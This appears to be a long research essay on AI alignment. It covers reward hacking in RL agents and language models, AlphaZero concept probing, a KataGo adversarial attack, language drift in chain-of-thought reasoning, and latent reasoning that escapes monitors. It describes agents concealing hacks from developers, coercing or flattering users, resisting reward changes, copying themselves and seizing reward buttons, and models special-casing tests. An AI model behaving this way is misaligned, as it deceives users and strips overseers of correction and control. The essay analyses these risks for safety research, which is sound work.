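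Byrnes admits that the chapter is vague and that his picture of it may be wrong. The network that Silver and Sutton describe is more flexible than a list of weights, since it can take in whatever the agent and user do, including their conversations. It could learn to give less reward for a shaken tracker after seeing one. Byrnes replies that putting a learning system inside the reward function changes how the agent games the reward but doesn't stop it from doing so. He gives examples and offers to find the loophole in any reward function someone writes down. This doesn't prove that every possible reward fails, and he thinks a good one probably exists and is looking for it. But Silver and Sutton haven't offered one that passes his test.

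An agent can also game user feedback. In the reading given in the chapter's footnote, feedback is the real objective, so the agent does best by getting the most positive feedback by any means, which could include forcing the user to give it. An agent could likewise change Silver's signals of distress and happiness without improving anyone's life.

Flattery is a milder case that involves no force. Byrnes, in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, says he wouldn't even call it reward hacking if the average user likes it, as he suspects the average user does. This is awkward for the bi-level scheme because if a learner enjoys hearing that their accent is excellent, their satisfaction goes up and the outer loop counts the flattery as a success.

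Punishing bad behaviour directly has a related problem. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), also by Byrnes, points out that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because a reward function can only respond to lies it detects. His *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) predicts that a powerful agent would end up avoiding detection rather than avoiding lies.

### When retraining stops working

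RL researchers already deal with reward hacking by trial and error. They train an agent, see what it does, and if they don't like it, they switch it off, change the reward or the environment, and start again. One well-known agent was supposed to race a boat in the video game *Coast Runners*, but it collected points by spinning in circles instead. Its designers could have removed the objects that gave the points, or rewarded it for passing waypoints along the course.

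Byrnes expects this method to keep working for some time and to make a lot of money. It fails once an agent can plan well enough to treat the programmers' intervention as one more obstacle to work around. He compares this to someone who packs a lunch because the cafeteria may be closed.

The coach's figures show why concealment would pay. Suppose it can foresee a year ahead, judges every plan by its present steps-only reward, and knows that it will have to coach honestly once the user finds the shaker. Its options are:

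- Coach honestly all year: 52 × 8 = 416
- Shake the tracker until the user finds out after 10 weeks, then coach: 10 × 30 + 42 × 8 = 636
- Shake the tracker all year without the user finding out: 52 × 30 = 1,560

Hiding the shaker is therefore worth 924 units to this agent, even though nobody rewarded it for deception. An agent that looked only a few hours ahead would have much less reason to hide anything, but it couldn't do the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

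An early agent that was bad at hiding things might give itself away, warning developers before an agent that was better at hiding them came along. Byrnes doubts this would help, because the developers would probably retrain the agent until the signs disappeared, believe they had fixed the problem, and carry on.

RL also has a built-in delay between a change in reward and a change in behavior, because an agent chooses plans using its value function, the learned estimate of how much reward to expect. That estimate can differ from the actual reward for things the agent has never tried. Byrnes gives the example of a person whose learned values lead them to refuse an addictive drug, even though the brain's reward system would respond positively to it. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which in effect edits their own reward function to match their values. An agent could similarly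 protect its current goals when its users want to change its reward.

In this respect, continual learning is safer than the usual practice of training a model and then freezing it. When an agent tries something new, the reward it receives corrects its estimate. *Foom & Doom 2* accepts that this fixes most such errors. The exceptions involve irreversible actions and actions the agent deliberately avoids. For example, lowering an agent's reward after it has copied itself to another computer does not remove the copy.

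### Sutton's answer

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X that April, and Byrnes answered him there. In his talks, Sutton has questioned the worry itself more than any particular step in the argument. In one that Byrnes quotes, he points out that the AIs people fear "don't even exist yet" and suggests that people may be projecting the threat onto an unfamiliar other. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he told a conference in Shanghai in September 2025 that the fear of AI is exaggerated and that some of the people and organisations stoking it benefit from it.

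Byrnes responds that the chapter itself makes predictions about agents that don't exist yet. If the way an algorithm works is a good enough guide to what future agents will be able to do, it should also be some guide to what they will try to do. This seems right. The motives of the people giving a warning also don't affect whether an agent can game a step count.

Sutton may also want less control than the bi-level scheme promises. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued at a Toronto event in 2023 that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy. Someone who holds that view can accept an unreliable outer loop. But the chapter sets out to describe agents that people can reliably steer towards whatever users want, which requires a reliable outer loop.

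### Would capable systems need a solution anyway?

One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that reward hacking limits capabilities as well as safety. AlphaZero could improve so far because a board game gives a program almost no way to cheat. If a company set a million AIs to work as researchers with a reward they could hack, the AIs might write papers that look good but don't hold up, and code that earns reward but doesn't work. Progress would stall until somebody found a general solution, which could then be used for alignment too.

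Byrnes's answer is to give people a reward button and tell them not to press it until they are sure they won't regret it. An agent told to earn a billion dollars would get its reward after the money was in the bank and the owner had checked where it came from. The owner wouldn't need to understand the business, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The commenter thought keeping people involved would destroy most of the value of automation. Byrnes pointed out that here the agent does all the work and a person only judges the result.

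He thinks the button would work until the agent could seize it. It would not work at all for alignment research, where experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are sound, so an agent could earn its reward with a convincing argument even if it was unsound.

Byrnes is right that a company can make money while the underlying problem remains, because customers will complain about software that crashes but not about a flaw none of them can see. His button, however, would give an agent only one reward for each completed company, and the agent would need a far better learning algorithm than today's to improve from so few. Developers in a hurry will prefer faster measures, such as automatic tests, which agents can hack. So the commenter may be right that hacking would slow progress for a while, but the eventual fix might still not cover the failures people can't see.

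Another commenter doubted that an agent would ever want to force its users' feedback, arguing that it would be too weak to do so while it was still learning and that attempts at manipulation would earn it negative feedback. Byrnes compared this to saying that AlphaZero, having learned that losing its queen is bad, could never discover a queen sacrifice. But AlphaZero could try sacrifices in millions of games without consequences, and an agent can't rehearse a takeover that way. The comparison fits small manipulations better, because an agent that talks to thousands of users a day can easily discover that ratings go up when it asks for them just after good news.

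### Hacking in current models

Gaming a fixed measure takes no foresight, as the burning boat shows. Language models do it too. According to a statement quoted in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Anthropic noticed during its evaluations that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, "occasionally" passed tests of its code by special-casing, which means writing code that returns the expected answers for the test inputs without solving the general problem. For example, a multiplication program that always returned 102 would pass if the only test were 17 × 6.

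Anthropic's statement establishes that a leading model did this, but gives no rate beyond "occasionally". *Foom & Doom 2* cites reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat much more than earlier language models did. These reports are weak evidence of frequency, because people are more likely to report a model that cheats than one that doesn't.

Language models also game learned preferences, as DeepSeek found with its helpfulness rewards. So far, these failures have often been easy to spot. A language model that optimises too hard against a reward model may print the same word over and over, which makes it useless but hardly dangerous. Byrnes accepts this and attributes it to the weakness of current RL algorithms. He expects better algorithms to produce agents that competently pursue the wrong goal.

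The later steps in Byrnes's argument depend on very capable planners. To hide a hack for months, an agent has to know what its users can see and when they are likely to look. To force their feedback, it also needs power over them. Byrnes derives these steps from how RL works, not from experiments. They apply most strongly to agents that learned little or nothing from human data. He thinks language models are safer for now because they get most of their behaviour from imitating people, who mostly don't turn on each other when circumstances change.

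It is less clear how well the fixes last. In the comments, Byrnes predicted that the big AI companies would soon correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 without any new ideas. The commenter who had argued that hacking limits capabilities also expected quick fixes, but thought the problem might return in larger systems. Two months later, *Foom & Doom 2* described RL on checkable tasks as a tradeoff that makes models more competent but also increases scheming. Some of the added scheming came from buggy training environments in which lying and cheating worked, and developers can repair those. Byrnes did not know whether the rest could ever be eliminated.

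Some fixes only limit the damage, and others fail. DeepSeek used preference rewards only briefly, which gave its model less time to exploit the reward model but did not correct the reward model's mistakes. R-Zero's repetition penalty failed whenever the Challenger reworded a question.

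## Whether the concepts stay human

A user who tells an agent not to harm anyone relies on the agent's concept of harm roughly matching their own. A language model can pick up such concepts from human text. Chess is a useful test case for learning without that text, because AlphaZero learned the game entirely from self-play and people have spent centuries naming the ideas that matter in it.

### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero's network

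AlphaZero's network converts a position into numbers and passes them through 20 layers. Each layer outputs 16,384 numbers, called activations, and none of them comes with a label. *Linear probing* tests whether they contain a concept that people use. A researcher picks something a program can calculate about a position, such as how safe White's king is, and looks for weights w and a constant b that predict it from one layer's activations z:

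prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

Fitting the probe's weights does not change the network. The researcher then tests the probe on new positions. The usual score is r², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to the total squared error from always guessing the average. Suppose three positions have true scores of −1, 0 and 1, and the probe predicts −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Its squared errors add up to 0.5, compared with 2 for always guessing the average of 0, so r² is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

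McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted probes for chess concepts at every layer and at many points in training. They took some concepts from the evaluation formula of Stockfish, the program AlphaZero had beaten, and programmed 116 more themselves. As a check, they probed the raw board and a network with random weights. Those probes mostly scored low, so training usually made the information readable.

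Many human concepts were readable in the trained network. In the 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues report that after 64,000 of a million training steps, a probe halfway through the network predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75. Other probes detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Many concepts became readable quite suddenly, around 32,000 steps.

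The researchers also used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. Material (the pieces each side has left) became important first, followed by king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). By 128,000 training steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a coauthor, noticed a similar order in games between successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing these measurements.

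Probes could hardly detect one human concept, the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop. Another, Stockfish's measure of material, became harder to read from the later layers after 100,000 training steps, perhaps because the network had already used the information or had begun to store it in a more complicated form. Most of the patterns that McGrath and colleagues found in the later layers remain unexplained. A successful probe shows only that the network contains information about a concept, not that it uses the information to choose moves.

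AlphaZero learned many of the same chess concepts as humans, but its openings developed differently. White has 20 possible first moves, and an untrained network gives them roughly equal probability, which amounts to log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits of variety. Training reduced this to an average of 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. Recorded human games became more varied over time, rising from 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is loose, because AlphaZero's record includes its play as a beginner, while the human record comes mostly from fairly expert players.

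### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probing can only find concepts that somebody has already defined. To look for new ones, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a list of numbers v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that at every step t

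v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺ is the activations along the preferred line, z⁻ is those along a worse one, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the activations are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 2) along the worse one, v = (1, 0) works, because 3 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2. Such a v is a candidate for the idea behind the plan. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something bad.

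Most candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice, first for teachability. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, to see whether it improved more than it did after training on random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

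The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857. The filter kept concepts that the directions from AlphaZero's games described better than those from human games, and removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Novel here means poorly represented in human games, so a player may still have thought of the concept.

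One concept that passed involves a queen sacrifice. A grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. In AlphaZero's line, the bishop first attacks from a different square, provokes a pawn move, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which in one continuation lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without that pawn move, White would be losing.

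The four grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' 2023 preprint were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster (anonymised) | Before study | After study |
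|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. One of the concepts they failed to learn was playing for space despite having fewer pieces. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such puzzle before studying, but rejected AlphaZero's move in another afterwards.

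The result is encouraging, but the study was small, and one player accounts for five of the 11 extra solutions. No control group studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so the players may have learned only to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely for people who look for unusual ideas professionally.

They suggest that AlphaZero gives concepts different weight because it learned under different conditions. It always faced an opponent as good as itself, and nothing in its training rewarded a quick win. People get tired, play against opponents who make mistakes, and often simplify a winning position to reduce the risk of a blunder.

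### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Self-taught programs can also lack a concept that any competent player has. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns mainly from self-play, as AlphaZero did. Researchers trained an attacking program solely to beat it, and the attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges whether certain groups of stones are in danger, which people can easily see. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which introduced the attack, reports that it works even when KataGo runs ten million simulations per move, and that one of its authors learned to beat several superhuman programs this way without a computer.

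In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added examples of the attack to the program's training. For the second, the researchers put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds of training against improving attackers. For the third, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a different kind of network. Each defended program then played against an attacker trained to beat it.

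| Program | Simulations per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on examples | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more examples | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. KataGo learned to beat any fixed attacker, and one new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. Even so, small variations on the original attack, which a person would handle in the same way, still defeated the defended programs.

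The failure also suggests a limit of probing. McGrath and colleagues tested their probes on positions from human games. A probe for whether a group of stones is safe could score very well on ordinary positions but reveal nothing about the unusual ones where KataGo goes wrong.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the mistake, because a program that plays only its equal may never explore the positions that would expose it. Human games might not have helped, since few people would play as badly as the attacker and such positions are probably rare in human records too. Human players seem to avoid the mistake because their understanding of capture extends to shapes they have never seen.

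### Do different minds find the same concepts?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* offers a reason to expect shared concepts even without shared data. *Natural Abstractions* summarises it as the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, meaning short summaries that keep the information useful for prediction. For example, a person or a machine predicting whether a gas will burst its container needs the gas's temperature and pressure, not the position of every molecule.

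*Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the hypothesis. One difficulty is that the best summary depends on what a system can observe and what it has to predict. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth himself also discusses unnatural abstractions in humans. If people use some concepts that other minds would not find, "harm" could be one of them.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the hypothesis is that neural networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks grow. A common test counts how many nearest neighbours two networks share for the same input. If one network places a picture of a dog closest to a wolf, a fox and a cat, and another places it closest to a wolf, a cat and a horse, they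 share two neighbours out of three. This overlap tends to increase with model size.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to. The extent of the convergence is also disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) write that a statistical correction preserved the growth in neighbour overlap but removed most of the growth in a measure of the overall layout. They argue that the correction could have caused that loss, so whether the whole layout converges remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that large-scale relationships converge, but that agreement weakens when the measure requires distances to match more closely. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the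 apparent agreement is spurious correlation.

Most of these networks learned from photographs and text that people produced, so they may converge because they share human data. Networks that learn from acting would be a better test, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored in models of actions and their results.

AlphaZero is therefore more relevant and provides some support. When McGrath and colleagues trained it again from a different random start, its concepts developed in much the same way. In Go, however, the attack on KataGo also worked against several other superhuman programs, which had apparently converged on a way of judging groups of stones that people do not share.

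### Finding "person" and "harm" inside a model

A system's ontology is the set of categories it uses to describe the world. *Ontology identification* is the problem of locating what people mean by a word such as "person" or "harm" inside a model that may divide the world differently. When MuZero plays chess, it plans with hidden states that need not match the board. A designer who wanted to reward it for keeping its queen in the moves it simulates would first have to find the queen in those hidden states.

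The designer of a household robot could use a probe to penalise injuries by collecting scenes, having people mark the ones where someone gets hurt, fitting the probe to those labels and subtracting its output from the reward. But the probe might instead detect that someone is about to complain, which would match the labels nearly as well. It would then miss injuries to people who are asleep or don't notice they are hurt. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes cannot distinguish a concept from something that reliably accompanies it. More test scenes help only if they include cases where one is present without the other and people can recognise which one it is.

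The model may also have no single feature that corresponds to the word "person". It could have separate features for warm bodies, voices and account holders, but none that groups them as people. Someone would then have to decide how to combine these features, and whether the combination should count an unconscious patient who can't speak and has no account.

Even a good match between a human concept and an agent's may not last. Stockfish's measure of material became harder to read from AlphaZero's later layers as training continued, and a probe fitted at the start could similarly stop working on an agent that learns for years. If the natural abstraction hypothesis were true of "person" and "harm", the problem would be easier because any capable model would contain something close to those concepts, though the designer would still have to find it.

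### From chess to social concepts

A self-taught system might form concepts that people already have, can learn, or cannot grasp. AlphaZero provides good evidence of shared concepts, such as the value of a queen, and tentative evidence of teachable ones. Schut and colleagues could not have found a concept beyond human understanding, because they kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples and then tested those on people. The unexplained patterns in AlphaZero's later layers may be beyond people, or researchers may not have worked them out yet. If people can learn a concept, they can use it to check the system's decisions; otherwise they have to judge the system by its results.

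Chess makes shared concepts especially likely because people and AlphaZero play by the same rules for the same result, so a queen is useful to both for the same reasons. A robot that handles objects would probably develop something like our concepts of weight and solidity in the same way. But whether a remark is rude depends on what people have come to expect from each other, and an agent that only meets copies of itself can't learn those expectations. An agent that lives among people would have good reason to predict their reactions, but it might learn which remarks make users leave instead of which ones hurt them. Harm is partly physical and partly social, so an agent that doesn't know local customs would recognise a broken arm more easily than a breach of privacy.

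When a task has more than one good answer, a system that learns without human data can settle on different answers in different training runs. AlphaZero did this in the Ruy Lopez, a popular chess opening in which Black has two replies that many experts now consider equally good. After one training run, its network gave 93% of its probability to the first reply, and after another it gave 89% to the second. Many human customs, like which side of the road to drive on, are also choices between workable options, and a system that learned alone could easily choose differently from people.

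## Whether the reasoning stays readable

Words are conventions too, and a language model learns them from human text. It uses them in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In chain-of-thought monitoring, an automatic monitor, usually another language model, reads this reasoning and flags anything suspicious, such as a plan to write code that handles a test's specific inputs instead of solving the general problem. Monitoring works only if the words keep roughly their usual meanings and the model writes down the steps that matter.

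### Why the wording can change

Suppose a model in training answers 17 × 6 twice, once writing "ten sixes are 60, seven sixes are 42, total 102" and once writing "60 42 so 102". Both attempts earn a reward of 1, and the training algorithm makes every word of both more probable. An attempt that began "blue kettle 60 42" would also earn 1 if it ended in 102. The working affects the reward only by making the right answer more or less likely, so the model gets no extra reward for being clear to a reader. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the chain of thought to the activations inside the network, which training also shapes only through their effect on the final answer.

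Leaving a model's written reasoning unsupervised has a safety advantage. If developers penalised a model for writing down a plan to cheat, it might learn to cheat without writing the plan down, much as Byrnes expects a penalty for lying to teach an agent not to get caught. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains that the company therefore tries not to supervise the reasoning process at all. It hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect it from this kind of pressure, and secondarily to stop other developers from training on it.

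Correcting a model's written reasoning may keep it from drifting away from ordinary language, but may also make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer. DeepSeek accepted some of that risk when it rewarded DeepSeek-R1 for keeping to one language.

### Three theorems about language drift

In *language drift*, a model's wording or word meanings move away from ordinary human language during training. Sullivan and Koller (2026) define it mathematically in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* and compare how much of it can occur under supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and under RL with verifiable rewards.

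For a question x, let P be the probability that people would write each possible combination of working and answer, and let π be the model's probability of writing it. The drift of the model is

LD(π) = average over questions x of KL(P(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))

Nobody can calculate P in practice, so the proofs treat it as unknown but fixed. Because P comes first in the formula, drift is large when the model almost never writes something that people often write.

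Sullivan and Koller prove three things, where R(π) is the model's expected reward:

- **RL allows unlimited drift.** Among all training runs in which the expected reward never falls, the largest possible LD(π) is infinite.
- **Supervised fine-tuning does not.** For any dataset and starting model there is a finite number γ such that LD(π) ≤ γ in every run where the fit to the dataset never gets worse.
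- **A cap on drift is also a cap on reward.** For every limit ε there is a looser limit δ such that max{R(π) : LD(π) ≤ δ} > max{R(π) : LD(π) ≤ ε}.

The proof about RL uses a hypothetical model that always writes the reasoning that people would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. It blends this model with the one that training started from. At step n, the original model's share of the blend is 1/(n + 1), so by step 99 it is only 1%. The reward rises at every step, while the probability of any ordinary reasoning shrinks towards zero and the drift grows without limit.

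Fine-tuning has a ceiling because a model that gives almost no probability to the solutions in its dataset fits the dataset badly. The ceiling may be very high, though, and it depends partly on how far the dataset itself is from ordinary writing. The proof also assumes that the source of the dataset gives every possible text at least a tiny probability.

Both results concern what training permits. In practice, RL changes a model in small steps from its starting point, and developers can add a KL penalty to keep it closer to that point. Sullivan and Koller also cite work suggesting that RL tends to find solutions near the original model, so they don't claim that RL causes drift by itself.

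### Does high reward require unreadable text?

The result about reward is the most worrying, because Sullivan and Koller infer from it that developers who want to advance the frontier with RL must accept more and more drift. But their measure of drift also counts changes other than a loss of readability.

Suppose a problem has two solutions in plain English, A and B, and people choose each half the time. One model also writes only plain English but picks A 99 times in a hundred. Its drift is

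0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614

in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. Another model writes gibberish half the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B:

| | Solution A | Solution B | Gibberish | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 50% | almost never | – |
| Model with a favourite solution | 99% | 1% | almost never | 1.61 |
| Model that often writes gibberish | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.69 |

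The fully readable model has more than twice the drift of the one that is unreadable half the time. If the readable model chose B only once in a million attempts, its drift would be 6.2, and every word would still be readable. This kind of narrowing is common in RL, as Yue and colleagues showed with their falling pass@256 scores.

Getting more answers right than people do also counts as drift. Suppose people answer a question correctly 70% of the time, and a model words its right and wrong solutions exactly as they do. If the model is right 90% of the time, its drift is 0.15, and if it is right 99.9% of the time, its drift is 1.46. A model that was never wrong would have infinite drift, however clear its English. The proof uses this fact to show that a model can't earn the maximum reward under any finite limit on drift, because the maximum requires never giving a wrong answer and people sometimes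 give one.

Sullivan and Koller accept that a change in the answers alone can produce the drift. They reply that if the model kept people's faulty working on a problem that people usually get wrong, but followed it with right answers, the working could no longer mean what it meant when people wrote it. That is true, but the model could also write correct working in plain words. Suppose one mathematician in a hundred would find a certain proof, and the other ninety-nine could follow it once they saw it. A model that produced the proof 99% of the time would drift by about 4.5 nats, and its reasoning would be perfectly readable.

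So the theorem does not show that high reward requires unreadable text. Sullivan and Koller have not yet run an experiment to test whether keeping the text readable lowers performance in practice. They cite DeepSeek's language reward as support, but that reward lowered performance only slightly. They also doubt that mixing languages counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too.

### An experiment with small models

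Sullivan and Koller tested whether RL makes reasoning harder to read than supervised fine-tuning does. They trained three base models, a Llama and a Gemma with 1 billion parameters each and a Qwen with 1.5 billion, on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems with written solutions. They trained each model five times with each method, changing the random seed each time, for 30 runs in all.

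To measure legibility, the researchers cut each chain of reasoning at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three small chat models then read each fragment, without the question, and guessed the final answer. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct. In a second test, the readers were the models from the other four training runs, which used the same starting model and the same kind of training.

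| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Correct after RL | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Correct after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to chat models, RL minus fine-tuning | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility to other runs, RL minus fine-tuning | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

The legibility rows show the difference summed over the whole length of the reasoning, so a negative number means the RL version was harder to follow. The RL versions of Llama and Gemma were harder to follow. For Qwen, there was almost no difference when chat models did the reading. The pattern held when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy.

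Sullivan and Koller explain the exception by what each model had to learn. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, but after answering one it went on to make up another, and the scoring program checked only the last answer. About two-thirds of its gain from RL came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve very few problems at first and had to learn new behaviour. They therefore propose that drift is a side effect of learning new kinds of reasoning, and that it hardly occurs when RL only sharpens what a model can already do. If they are right, the dispute over sharpening also bears on safety, because the training runs that teach a model the most would also be the most likely to change its language.

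The second test suggests that separate RL runs drift in different directions. For both Llama and Gemma, RL runs were worse at reading each other's reasoning than fine-tuned runs were, even though the RL runs had started from the same model and practised on the same problems. If a developer used one such run to monitor another, the monitor might not understand the reasoning it was checking.

The evidence is thin, however. The explanation rests on a contrast between Qwen and two other models, and Qwen differs from them in more than its starting score. The comparison is also with models that had just learned to imitate clear human solutions, so some of the gap may exist because fine-tuning made the working easier to follow, rather than because RL made it harder. A fragment can also be hard to guess from because the model restates the question before doing any sums, as several of the RL examples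 do.

The drift was also mild. In a problem about the discounted price of grooming a dog, the RL-trained Llama model called the $100 grooming fee "the total cost of the dog". In another, it wrote that two fewer than 25 is "2 - 25 = 23". A person can work out what both mean. Sullivan and Koller note that none of this is nearly as hard to read as the reasoning of some frontier models.

They checked that the small models used their written working. When they replaced a model's working with working of similar length from another problem, the model's original answer became much less probable.

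### Illegible passages in larger models

In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, the model's reasoning included the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" among ordinary remarks about final code steps. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose found in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) that frontier reasoning models sometimes produce such passages within otherwise valid reasoning. When Jose removed the illegible parts, performance fell considerably.

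These passages may be shorthand. A person's notes for a talk can be useless to anyone else, and a model that gains nothing by being clear might abbreviate in the same way. Sullivan and Koller describe supporting work by Zhu and colleagues, who used only prompts to get language models to compress text into a form that people couldn't read. The models could still use it about as well as the original. Users already see a milder shorthand in "Claudish", the clipped style of Anthropic's models. People have built translators that turn "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge".

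The passages could also result from a flaw in training. RL reinforces everything in a successful answer, so a model could pick up verbal tics that don't help it reach the answer.

Jose's result suggests that the illegible passages are not just clutter, but it is not conclusive, because deleting part of a model's reasoning makes it continue from text it would never have written, and that alone could lower its score. A better test would replace each illegible passage with a plain-English version of what it might mean. If performance recovered, the model needed only the content, and a monitor could in principle learn to translate the passages.

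### Reasoning without words

A model could also stop writing its reasoning down. To write each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. It uses the vector to give every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one, and feeds that token back in as input for the next step. Most of the information in the vector is lost when the model picks a token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has room for 64,000 bits, though no network could use all of that reliably.

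In *continuous* or *latent* reasoning, the network feeds the vector itself into the next step instead of picking a word. The vector could represent several unfinished ideas at once, which a single word can't. Silver and Sutton had something like this in mind when they suggested that agents might come to think in continuous numbers. A monitor would have nothing to read until the model wrote its answer, though someone could still probe the vectors for known concepts, as researchers did with AlphaZero.

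A less drastic change is the *looped transformer*, which runs its calculations through the same layers several times before writing each word. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had used this method, also called recurrent depth, in part of its GPT-6 Astra model. Reusing layers saves computing power, but some of the reasoning steps never appear in the text.

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research has proposed measuring this by *opaque serial depth*, building on work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Opaque serial depth is roughly the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that a model can complete without writing anything down. The number of layers gives a rough estimate. A network with 60 layers can do about 60 steps in a row before it has to produce a word. Looping all the layers four times would allow 240 steps, and feeding vectors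 back for a thousand steps would allow 60,000. Redwood Research wants AI companies to disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs permit.

The measure shows what an architecture allows, but a model may not use all of it. Raschka questions whether Astra's loops have much to do with hidden reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two open looped models on eight tasks. On most tasks, the models wrote out about as much reasoning with eight loops as with four. The extra loops might still do some reasoning that the text leaves out.

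For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts about threats to monitoring, including designs that reason without words, and found them divided on whether such designs will become dominant. A developer that adopted one would gain efficiency but lose its easiest way of checking what the model was doing.

### Monitoring at the end of 2026

Meanwhile, ordinary models are becoming harder to monitor. Pachocki writes that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, better pretraining lets them solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

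The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has measured the last of these. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out its working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student about six minutes. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought could miss all of this reasoning.

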